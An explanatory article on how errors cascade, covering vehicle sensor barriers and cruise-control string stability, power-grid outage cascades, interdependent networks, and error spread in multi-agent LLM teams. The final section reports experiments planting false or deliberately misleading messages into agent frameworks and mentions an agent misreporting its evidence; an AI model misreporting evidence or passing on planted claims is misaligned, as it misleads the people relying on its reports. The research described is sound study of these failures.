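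The limit is a compromise between rejecting good readings and accepting bad ones. If normal readings follow a bell curve and arrive ten times a second, a limit of three standard deviations rejects a good reading about every 37 seconds. A limit of six does so less than once a year, but it lets much larger errors through. A *false trip* is when a barrier acts although nothing is wrong.

The bell curve also leaves out real sudden events. When a child runs into the road, the correct readings and the correct braking command both change suddenly, so they look like errors. In the Autoware experiment, 97 percent of protection failures at the final gate were false trips, in which the barrier replaced a real sudden change with a recent average. Such a barrier is therefore most likely to be wrong in an emergency. Uber's pause had a similar weakness because it delayed braking for real alarms as well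 as false ones.

The system also needs a substitute for a rejected or late value. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, write that when a control program misses its deadline, the system usually repeats the last command or sends zero. They argue that the harm depends on when the miss occurs. Repeating the last steering command is probably fine on a straight road but dangerous halfway through a swerve. They therefore prefer to limit how far the car may stray from its ideal path and work out which patterns of missed deadlines keep it within that limit. A designer might then allow, for example, two misses in any ten cycles instead of demanding none.

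The other barrier is a simple guard between the planner and the actuators. The guard might calculate whether the car could still stop in the space ahead if it carried out the planned command, and brake if the car could not. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends protecting AI components with conventional guards that engineers can fully understand and verify, because Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone cannot justify enough trust in the AI. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. Showing by tests alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years.

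A guard is well placed at the end of the chain, where Autoware masked almost no errors itself, but it needs accurate information about what is in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards on vehicles often need AI perception for this, so the guard may share the planner's error. In Tempe, Uber's software did not locate the woman in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a guard that relied on it would have approved the plan up to then. Volvo's emergency braking was closer to a real guard because it had its own radar and camera. A second system also needs a rule for which command takes priority, which Uber and Volvo worked out only after the crash.

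### Down a line of cars

Errors can pass between cars that exchange no data, because each car reacts to the one in front. If a car brakes for a shadow, the next one has to slow down too. It may slow by less or by more than the first car did, and the cars behind it will react in turn.

The *amplification factor* is the size of a disturbance as it leaves a part divided by its size as it enters. For a car in a line, this is the swing in its speed divided by the swing in the speed of the car ahead. The factor depends on frequency, since a car may smooth out quick jerks but amplify slow changes. A line of cars is *string stable* if the factor is at most 1 at every frequency, so that no disturbance grows as it travels back.

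Small differences in the factor compound quickly because each car multiplies the disturbance it receives. With a factor of 1.1, a disturbance is 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as large after 20 cars, so a 2 mph dip in speed becomes a 13 mph dip. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.12 of its original size. A single car that absorbs disturbances can offset most of the growth caused by the others. If one of the 20 cars had a factor of 0.2 and the rest had 1.1, the disturbance would end up 1.2 times as large.

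*Adaptive cruise control* keeps a car at a set distance in time from the car ahead, and many cars now have it. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe it with a simple model:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here T is the desired time gap in seconds, k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its distance, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. If the sensors had no delay, the line would be string stable when

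k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer gap and a stronger response to the other car's speed both make this condition easier to satisfy. Sensor delay makes it harder, because the car reacts to where things were a moment ago.

### Tests on the road

Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018, made by two manufacturers. In each test, a lead car changed speed in a set pattern and the test car followed it under adaptive cruise control. The team used recordings from over 1,200 miles of driving to estimate k₁, k₂, T and the sensor delay for each model at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven models were string unstable at both settings. Their values give between 0.3 and 0.9 on the left side of the condition above, and stability requires at least 2. One model had a time gap of 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting. To be stable with nothing else changed, it would have needed a gap of about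 2.5 seconds, and more once its sensor delay is included.

The team then put seven cars of that model in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and each following car braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which means the disturbance grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. This took the last car below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. At that rate of growth, the eleventh follower would have stopped. The mathematical model had predicted a milder slowdown, so it probably underestimated the instability of the real cars.

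String-unstable vehicles can amplify some disturbances and damp others. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested a 2015 electric car and found it string unstable, but calculated that moderately long lines of such cars would damp some disturbances. The likely reason is that the effect depends on a disturbance's frequency. In the model above, without sensor delay, the car in the eight-vehicle test amplifies speed changes that take longer than about 23 seconds to repeat and damps quicker ones.

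More recent work broadly supports these results, though much of it reviews older tests. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which two cars using adaptive cruise control followed a human driver and were string unstable. It also describes a drive of almost 500 kilometres on public roads in which seven automated cars had trouble staying in line because other drivers kept cutting in. Long unbroken lines of identical cars may therefore be uncommon, which would limit how far a disturbance can grow. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that some studies found better damping at longer gap settings, while others found growing oscillations.

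It is less clear whether adaptive cruise control is worse than human driving, because people also cause traffic jams that seem to have no origin. Gunter and colleagues thought that commercial systems might still do better than people. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found the opposite in a simulation with 24 following cars. Average speeds were almost equal, but speeds varied more under adaptive cruise control, with a standard deviation of 47 km/h against 27 km/h for human drivers. The simulation used the settings of a single commercial system. It also probably exaggerates the effect, since its cars had a typical acceleration of 8.5 m/s², close to the hardest braking a car can manage.

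Automation can also calm traffic. Gunter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one autonomous car, driving among other cars on a circular track, removed the stop-and-go waves. The 2018 cars were therefore unstable because of how manufacturers had designed them, not because automated driving is always unstable.

### Radio links and shorter gaps

Cars can avoid much of the sensor delay by radioing their speed and braking to the cars behind. A following car can then start to brake almost as soon as the car ahead does. Engineers call this *cooperative* adaptive cruise control. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports an experiment with four connected vehicles whose control settings met the condition for string stability.

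The main attraction of linking cars is that they can drive closer together. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, gives a maximum of about 4,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, or one every 0.9 seconds, if every car has the link. Ordinary adaptive cruise control would make little difference to capacity. The gap still has a lower limit. In simulations of one controller, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances could grow at a gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds.

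Shorter gaps leave less time to react if a message fails to arrive. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second with a 0.4-second gap, which is 12 metres, and both can brake equally hard. If the second car starts braking 0.1 seconds after the first, it loses 3 metres of the gap and stops safely. If the link fails and the car must rely on its own sensors, it may start 0.5 seconds late. It then needs 15 metres and hits the car in front. The sensor delays that Gunter and colleagues estimated for the 2018 cars ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, although emergency braking systems may react faster than cruise control. At a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, even the longest of these delays would have left room to stop.

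The radio link makes late braking rarer, but if engineers use that improvement to shorten the gap between cars, late braking is more likely to cause a collision when it does happen. The cars behind are just as close together, so one collision can lead to several more. The 2025 review mentions a controller designed to prevent such chain collisions when communication partly fails.

A car that loses its link could keep acting on the last message it received. This works while the car ahead keeps a steady speed but fails if that car has just begun to brake. The car could also fall back to a longer gap. Widening the gap from 12 to 45 metres takes about 17 seconds at 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead, and the gap is too short for much of that time. If a whole line loses its links at once and every car opens its gap at this rate, the slowdowns add up, and the tenth follower would have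 to slow from 30 metres per second to 10. Widening the gaps would therefore itself send a large disturbance down the road.

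## What decides whether an error dies out or spreads

A braking car disturbs only the car behind it, but a failed server or power line may bring down several others, or none. Researchers who study these systems therefore usually count failures instead of measuring how one disturbance grows. Their basic measure is the *propagation ratio*, R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Every cascade eventually dies out if R is below 1, but a single error can spread through most of the system if R is above 1.

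### Adding up a cascade

The simplest model is a *branching process*, which works like a family tree. Each failure independently causes a random number of others, R on average, and each of those does the same. One error leads on average to R failures in the first step, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, the total, including the original error, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

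To see why, call the average total T. The first failure counts as one, and each of the R failures it causes starts a cascade of average size T. So T = 1 + R × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R).

| R | Average number of failures | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |

The last column assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is a good approximation when a failure has a small chance of affecting each of many other parts.

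Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage, just as halving the number of errors would. But it also cuts the number of cascades with 100 or more failures by a factor of about twelve, while halving the errors only halves that number. The better investment also depends on what each option costs. The same reduction in R achieves much less in a system far from the threshold. For example, going from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the average cascade only from 2 failures to 1.7.

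The formula also shows that errors could become rarer but do more damage in total. Suppose better sensors cut errors tenfold, but closer connections raise R from 0.5 to 0.95. Each error then leads to 20 failures instead of 2, so the yearly number of failures stays the same. If R rises to 0.98 instead, the yearly number is two and a half times what it was before the changes.

Very large cascades become more likely near R = 1 because a cascade that has grown has little tendency to shrink. At R = 0.99, a cascade that reaches a dozen failures in one step will have almost as many in the next, on average, whereas at R = 0.5 it would average six, then three. Most cascades still stop early, because even at R = 0.99 a failure has a 37 percent chance of causing no others. The average size is therefore a poor guide to a typical cascade, since at R = 0.99 it is 100 failures but 93 percent of cascades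 are smaller. Even at R = 1.5, above the threshold, about 42 percent of errors die out by chance.

### Measuring R on a power grid

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and his colleagues have estimated R from utilities' outage records. These records don't reliably show which outage caused which, so the researchers rely on timing. They assign outages more than an hour apart to different cascades, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, they assign outages more than a minute apart to different stages, because automatic protection finishes within a minute. Their estimate of R is the number of outages after the first stage divided by the total number of outages.

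*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applied this method to nine years of records from a system with about 200 lines. Of 396 outages, 100 came after the first stage, so R was about 0.25. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) found an R of 0.29 in 8,864 outages at a North American utility. At that value, each initial outage leads to about 1.4 outages in total, including itself.

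R changes greatly during a cascade, which the average doesn't show. Each outage in the first stage led to only 0.18 outages in the next. R then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at roughly 0.75, at which each outage leads to a total of four, counting itself. So most cascades stop at once, but those that get past the first few stages are much harder to stop. Dobson and Carreras calculated that lowering R in the early stages would do the most to prevent long cascades. Their model closely matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes, but its values of R came from the same records, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

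R may rise because each lost line weakens the grid, or because long cascades happen mostly on bad days, when R is high from the start. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, estimated that 3.7 percent of cascades during storms reach ten or more stages, compared with 0.4 percent at other times. Storms also make R harder to interpret, because one storm can knock down several lines and the timing method counts these common-cause failures as a cascade. Ren and Dobson acknowledge that an outage in one stage need not cause those in the next.

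Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, tested how much of R came from outages that fell close together by chance. When they assigned random times to the 10,942 outages, R fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the measured R. The test does not rule out storms as a cause of the rest, because randomizing the times also separates outages caused by the same storm.

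Counting only line outages may also underestimate R. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) used simulated cascades to track line outages together with lost customer load and isolated substations. The combined estimates put the system closer to the threshold than estimates based on any one type of failure.

### Networks with uneven connections

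A single R treats all parts alike, but some parts of a network have many more connections than others. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases, and their solution also works for errors that spread from neighbour to neighbour. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard test. An error can persist if

β × λ > δ

where β is the rate at which a faulty part passes the error to each neighbour, δ is the rate at which faulty parts recover, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. If β × λ is less than δ, the error dies out.

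The connection matrix is a table with a row and a column for every part and a 1 wherever two parts are linked. To find its largest eigenvalue, give every part the number 1, then repeatedly replace each part's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The eigenvalue is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. It can be thought of as the effective number of neighbours through which an error can spread. If every part has four links, it is exactly 4. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the eigenvalue never exceeds the number of links of the best-connected part.

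Hubs can make the eigenvalue much larger than the average number of links per part. If a hub is linked to 100 parts that have no other links, the eigenvalue is 10, although the average part has only about two links. The hub can infect many parts, and any of them can infect it again after it recovers.

Suppose every part has four links, a faulty part passes the error along each link at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and faulty parts recover at a rate of 0.5 per minute. Then β × λ is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the error dies out. If the owners give each part eight links, β × λ rises to 0.8 and the error can persist, even though no part has become less reliable.

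*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that the same eigenvalue sets the threshold in a wide range of epidemic models, provided that links work in both directions. But being above the threshold does not always mean an error will spread far, especially if each part can fail only once. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring, in which every part has two neighbours and the eigenvalue is 2. If a failed part has a single 60 percent chance of passing the error to each neighbour, 0.6 × 2 is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. Yet the average cascade on a large ring has only four failures, because after the first step, one of each newly failed part's two neighbours has always failed already.

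The test is not useful for a one-way chain, such as the programs between a car's sensors and its brakes. Suppose there are six programs, and each passes its output only to the next. In the repeated sums, the first program receives nothing, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The second program's drops to 0 in the next round, and after six rounds every number is 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 0, and the test predicts that any error will die out, however easily it crosses each link.

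This is correct, because an error that reaches the last program can't spread any further. But if the error has a 0.92 probability of crossing each link, it has a 66 percent chance (0.92⁵) of crossing all five, and the last program may control the brakes. For a chain, designers should multiply the probabilities along the path instead. The same caution applies to the epidemic thresholds that researchers have fitted to groups of AI agents, since agents often pass work along a chain.

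### Load that shifts to the survivors

Failures can also spread because the surviving parts have to take over the work of the failed ones. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally and each runs at 80 percent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 89 percent. If a second fails, the remaining eight run at 100 percent. If a third fails, the other seven are loaded to 114 percent and all fail. No single value of R describes this system, because the first two failures cause no others and the third causes all the remaining lines to fail.

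Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled the same process on large networks. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed percentage of that load. When Motter and Lai removed a node, traffic took new routes, and any node whose load now exceeded its capacity failed. Those failures rerouted traffic again, and the process continued until no more nodes failed.

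In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few heavily loaded hubs and 20 percent spare capacity, removing the most loaded node cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100 percent spare capacity, the largest connected group shrank by more than a fifth. Removing a random node usually did little damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. A network in which every node had three links had no cascades even with 5 percent spare capacity.

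Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US power grid. Removing one heavily loaded node broke the grid up so much that the largest connected group held less than half of the nodes, even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed. This result is probably less reliable than the others, because electricity flows along all available routes at once, according to their resistance and similar properties, rather than following the shortest path.

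Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much such physical details matter. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid with a simplified version of the real flow equations. The size of the blackouts had a correlation of only 0.48 with a measure based solely on how the grid is connected, the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach. Many failures that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts. Failures of heavily loaded nodes were the most dangerous. Removing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes.

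Simple models compared more favourably in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020), where the Motter–Lai model and a power-flow model produced similar distributions of blackout sizes. In both, the rules for when overloaded parts fail determined whether blackouts came in all sizes or were nearly always either very small or very large. So simple models can be useful for studying how often large cascades happen, but predicting which failure will start one requires modelling the physics of power flow.

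### Networks that depend on each other

A power station may need a communication network to control it, and that network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other. A node works only if it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network and its partner works. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. This cuts off more nodes in the second network from its main cluster, so their partners in the first fail too, and so on.

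A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each, while two interdependent random networks need an average of about 2.46. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes at random before it loses its main cluster, but the interdependent pair can lose only 39 percent.

The pair also fails with less warning. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, about 31 percent of the nodes still work together just before the threshold, and losing slightly more nodes destroys the whole cluster. Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they weaken the pair because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

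*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates its model with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003. Its pictures show the model run on maps of the Italian power and communication networks, with each server assigned to the nearest power station. They show that such a cascade is possible, but they don't reconstruct the real one. Havlin and colleagues also report that the collapse becomes gradual again when few enough nodes depend on the other network. It was abrupt when 80 percent of nodes did and gradual when 10 percent did. Giving some of the servers emergency power supplies would reduce this dependence.

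Physicists have confirmed the abrupt collapse in a laboratory material. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, placed two superconducting layers on either side of a film that conducts heat but not electricity. Each layer lost superconductivity gradually when warmed separately. When both layers carried enough current, spots that stopped superconducting in one heated the other, and both layers lost superconductivity abruptly at the same time.

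The theory therefore works where the dependence resembles the model, but the details still affect the outcome. In the model, a dependency is equally strong at any distance, whereas heat weakens as it spreads. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that long-range thermal links could make the material more stable.

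For power grids, the most serious objection is that communication links also help to stop cascades. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated the Polish grid with a communication network that let a control centre see overloads and reduce supply or demand. After 5 percent of nodes failed, more coupling between the networks reduced the damage, even when power cuts could disable communication nodes. More coupling increased the damage only in a deliberately bad design, in which losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at that location. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues includes only the harm that links can do, so the safest amount of coupling in that model is always zero.

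### How much interconnection is best

Links between similar networks, such as neighbouring power grids, let each network absorb some of the other's excess load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a *sandpile* model, in which grains, which represent load, fall on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may topple too.

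One study connected two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising that share from almost zero to about 7.5 percent cut the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network by about 70 percent. Beyond that point, the chance rose again. The first few links carry load away to a network that usually absorbs it. With more links, load returns more easily and cascades spread in from the other network. New links also increase the total load the system can hold, which allows larger cascades.

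The best amount of interconnection depends on whose losses you want to limit. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, so two grid owners who each add links to protect themselves could make the whole system more dangerous. More links also made small cascades more common. When the networks differed in capacity, the one with less capacity did best with about 5 percent of its nodes connected to the other network, and the one with more did best with about 30 percent.

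This optimum may not exist in ordinary power grids. In the sandpile model, a grain that lands on a node with k links has a 1 in k chance of toppling it, and toppling sends out k grains. Each grain therefore moves one more on average, so R is always 1. The measured R for power lines is much lower, at least in the early stages of a cascade. The model also leaves out the physics of electricity. Korkali and colleagues found that either no coupling or full coupling was best in each of their models, never an intermediate amount. The sandpile result is perhaps best read as a warning that a few links and many links can have opposite effects.

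### Robust yet fragile

Engineers who protect a system against the errors they expect can leave it more exposed to others. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that this is typical of systems designed for high performance. Such systems are robust to the uncertainties their designers planned for but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

The standard example is a forest with firebreaks. Suppose a strip of forest has 120 plots, its owner can afford five firebreaks, and a fire burns the whole section in which it starts. Ninety percent of sparks land in the 12 plots beside a road. With evenly spaced breaks, every fire burns 20 plots. The owner can do better by dividing the 12 plots by the road into three sections of 4 and the rest into three sections of 36. The average fire then burns only 7.2 plots, though the worst burns 36. If the road closes and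 sparks start to land evenly everywhere, the average rises to 32.8 plots, compared with 20 under even spacing.

*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of internet servers, which cope well with changes in traffic but are very sensitive to software bugs. Ariane 5 was also vulnerable to software bugs because its backup unit was identical to the primary one.

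This supports part of the argument that rarer errors do more damage. Firebreaks by the road make fires there smaller, and the forest elsewhere becomes more vulnerable only because the owner had a limited number of breaks and moved them to the road instead of adding new ones. Fragility also depends partly on what the designer chooses to optimise. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer replied to Carlson and Doyle that a designer who puts extra weight on avoiding total ruin will build a more robust system than one who maximises the average yield.

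### Checking the models against real grids

Researchers have often taken the sizes of blackouts as evidence that power grids operate near the threshold. The sizes roughly follow a *power law*, in which large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Branching processes near R = 1 produce the same pattern, but Carlson and Doyle showed that optimised designs can also produce it far from any threshold. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the pattern to city sizes, which also follow a power law, because the size of a blackout depends largely on the biggest city it reaches.

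The pattern alone therefore cannot show that a grid is near R = 1. Line outage records suggest that the grid Dobson and Carreras studied usually was not. In those records, a cascade with twice as many outages was about seven times rarer, while at R = 1 it should be a little under three times rarer.

The records also show that failures often jump to distant lines. Dobson and colleagues found that the next stage of a cascade was on an immediately neighbouring line in only 17 percent of cases, on the same line in 23 percent, and further away in the other 60 percent. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. Models in which errors pass only between neighbours, including the epidemic threshold, therefore miss most of how line outages spread. Outages within a single minute are more local, and *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) reports that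 they mostly form one connected patch of the grid.

Dobson and colleagues compared these distances with a detailed simulation of overloaded lines. The simulation matched the long jumps fairly well but produced too few short ones, probably because it left out faults in the protective equipment. They note that failures can plausibly spread through a power grid in dozens of ways, and that each simulation includes only some of them.

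Nearly all of this evidence comes from power grids, where utilities routinely record the minute each line fails. Dobson suggested applying the same method to other infrastructure. He estimated that the method needs about 1,000 cascades to be usefully accurate, which the utility he studied accumulated in roughly two years.

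## How errors spread among AI agents that work together

Errors are easier to follow through a team of AI agents than through a power grid, because agents mostly work through written messages that software can log. Researchers can also introduce an error on purpose and track how it spreads without risking a blackout. In some experiments a single error reached every agent, while in others the team corrected much of what went wrong.

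A typical team divides a job into roles. One agent might plan a data analysis, a second write the code and a third review it. Each agent's language model works from its *context*, the text it receives before it writes anything. The context can include instructions, documents, results from tools and messages from other agents.

### How a mistake becomes a consensus

Suppose the planning agent writes that a company's sales data has moved to a new file, when that file is really an old copy. The coding agent reads this message and writes a program that loads the old copy. The review agent approves the program because it matches the plan. The planning agent then reads the approval and reports that the team has confirmed the file, although the three agents' apparent agreement comes entirely from the planning agent's original mistake.

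The coding agent in this example never repeated the claim, but its program is useless unless the claim is true. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted an error if its output states the error or depends on it. A search for the original wording would miss the second case. Agents also reword what they pass on, which makes it hard to trace a failure back to its source.

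Besides getting facts wrong, an agent can misreport its evidence. For example, it may write "according to the log" about something the log doesn't contain. If the next agent receives only the message, it can't detect the error.

All of this is a cascade, unlike the common-cause failures that occur when agents on similar models make the same mistake separately.

### One planted error in six frameworks

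Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks for building agent teams. Each team had three or four agents, usually including a reviewer. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents adopted it.

The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89 percent of agents in the sixth, LangChain, and reviewers did not reliably stop it. LangChain and MetaGPT run their agents in sequence, so the error advanced one agent at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a coordinator hands out work, and the error spread to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, the agents share one conversation, and the error reached all of them within three steps.

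These figures describe how an error spreads once an agent has adopted it. They are little help in estimating how often an agent would adopt one, because models are trained to follow their standing instructions and the first agent had little reason to question the notice. Xie and colleagues don't name the model that ran the agents, so it's also unclear how much the result depends on using a weak model.

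A second experiment suggests that the first step in spreading an error is often the hardest. This time the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message while teams of agents analysed data, solved maths problems or answered general-knowledge questions. In most settings, a plainly worded claim almost never reached the final result, though it did in 47 percent of MetaGPT's runs on maths problems. Messages written to mislead the agents got through in more than three quarters of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where they got through in about 30 to 50 percent.

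An agent's ordinary mistake probably falls between these cases. Nobody designed it to mislead, but language models tend to express wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

### Where the error enters

How far an error spreads can depend heavily on which agent has it first. When Xie and colleagues planted an error with LangGraph's coordinator, it reached 100 percent of agents, but when they planted the same error with a worker, it reached 9.7 percent. In CrewAI the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. A worker's error can reach the other workers only through the coordinator, so it doesn't spread to them if the coordinator ignores it.

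The worker figures are surprisingly low. If they are average shares of the team, as in the first experiment, one affected agent in a team of four would make up 25 percent. In that case, the worker itself must often not have used the error, perhaps because the coordinator never gave it a relevant task.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar contrast when they gave factual errors to different teams, which were answering questions about Wikipedia articles. An error given to one agent reduced the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the agents' shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points. The second case is largely a common-cause failure, because several agents received the error directly.

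Xie and colleagues use the general network threshold as a warning sign, although every one-way chain counts as safe by that measure. In their own calibration test with five agents in sequence, about 92 percent of agents repeated a planted codeword. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had nothing to correct, but the test shows how easily text passes down such a chain.

Errors are probably harder to correct late, because more of the work already depends on them, but the evidence for this is thin. Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second, fourth or sixth step and found 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" respectively. But this measure counts the faulty material that the team produced before the correction, so a later correction scores worse almost by definition. The higher scores mean that there is more to clean up, but they aren't evidence that agents resist being corrected.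 A better test would compare how often early and late corrections lead to a correct final result.

### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and nine models: three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

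The factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the text that agents produced while working. The factor of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The researchers estimate that teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Their average success rates imply even smaller increases for most teams, as the last column shows.

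| Team | Reported factor | Extra turns | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | – | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The factor for independent agents cannot describe errors spreading from one agent to another, because those agents never exchange messages. The system joins their answers together without comparing them. The factor also cannot describe the total amount of work, since independent teams took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent. The paper's introduction makes the factor easy to misread, because it describes individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

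The factor also did little to explain which teams succeeded. In a statistical model that included other features of the teams, such as efficiency and the number of messages, it had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). It appeared to matter more on tasks where single agents already did well (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many effects at once. The test was also weak, because Kim and colleagues assigned one value to each kind of team and used it for every task. With only five values, the analysis could hardly separate the factor from other differences between the teams.

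The 17.2 and 4.4 are therefore not amplification factors in the sense used for a line of cars. The difference between independent and coordinated teams is probably real, but it amounts to about 18 percent more failed tasks for independent teams and almost no increase for coordinated ones.

### When teams correct errors

Some tasks suit teams well. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35 percent and a team with a coordinator scored 63 percent, an improvement of 81 percent. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. But independent agents also did 57 percent better than a single agent, so most of the gain came from dividing up the search, which does not require correcting errors.

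Teams did badly at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Single agents completed 57 percent of these tasks, while teams completed between 17 and 35 percent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Teams and single agents had the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, so every message between teammates left fewer tokens for the task. The gap might be smaller if teams had much larger budgets.

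Kim and colleagues also found that single agents left out information they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases. Among groups of agents, the rate was 8 percent with a coordinator, 11 percent when agents debated with each other and 24 percent when they worked independently. Coordination created new errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in about 2 percent of cases with a coordinator but 12 percent when agents had both a coordinator and direct messages. The combined arrangement also made numerical errors slightly more common, because rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

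Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 23 percent fewer factual errors overall than single agents, and 31 percent fewer in finance, where numbers are relatively easy to verify. But they completed about as many tasks as single agents, as the table shows. Having to coordinate seems to have hurt the teams about as much as catching errors helped them.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors shrank when agents worked in sequence. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the evidence supported less well. The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in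 chains of two and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three, giving amplification factors of 0.84 and 0.64.

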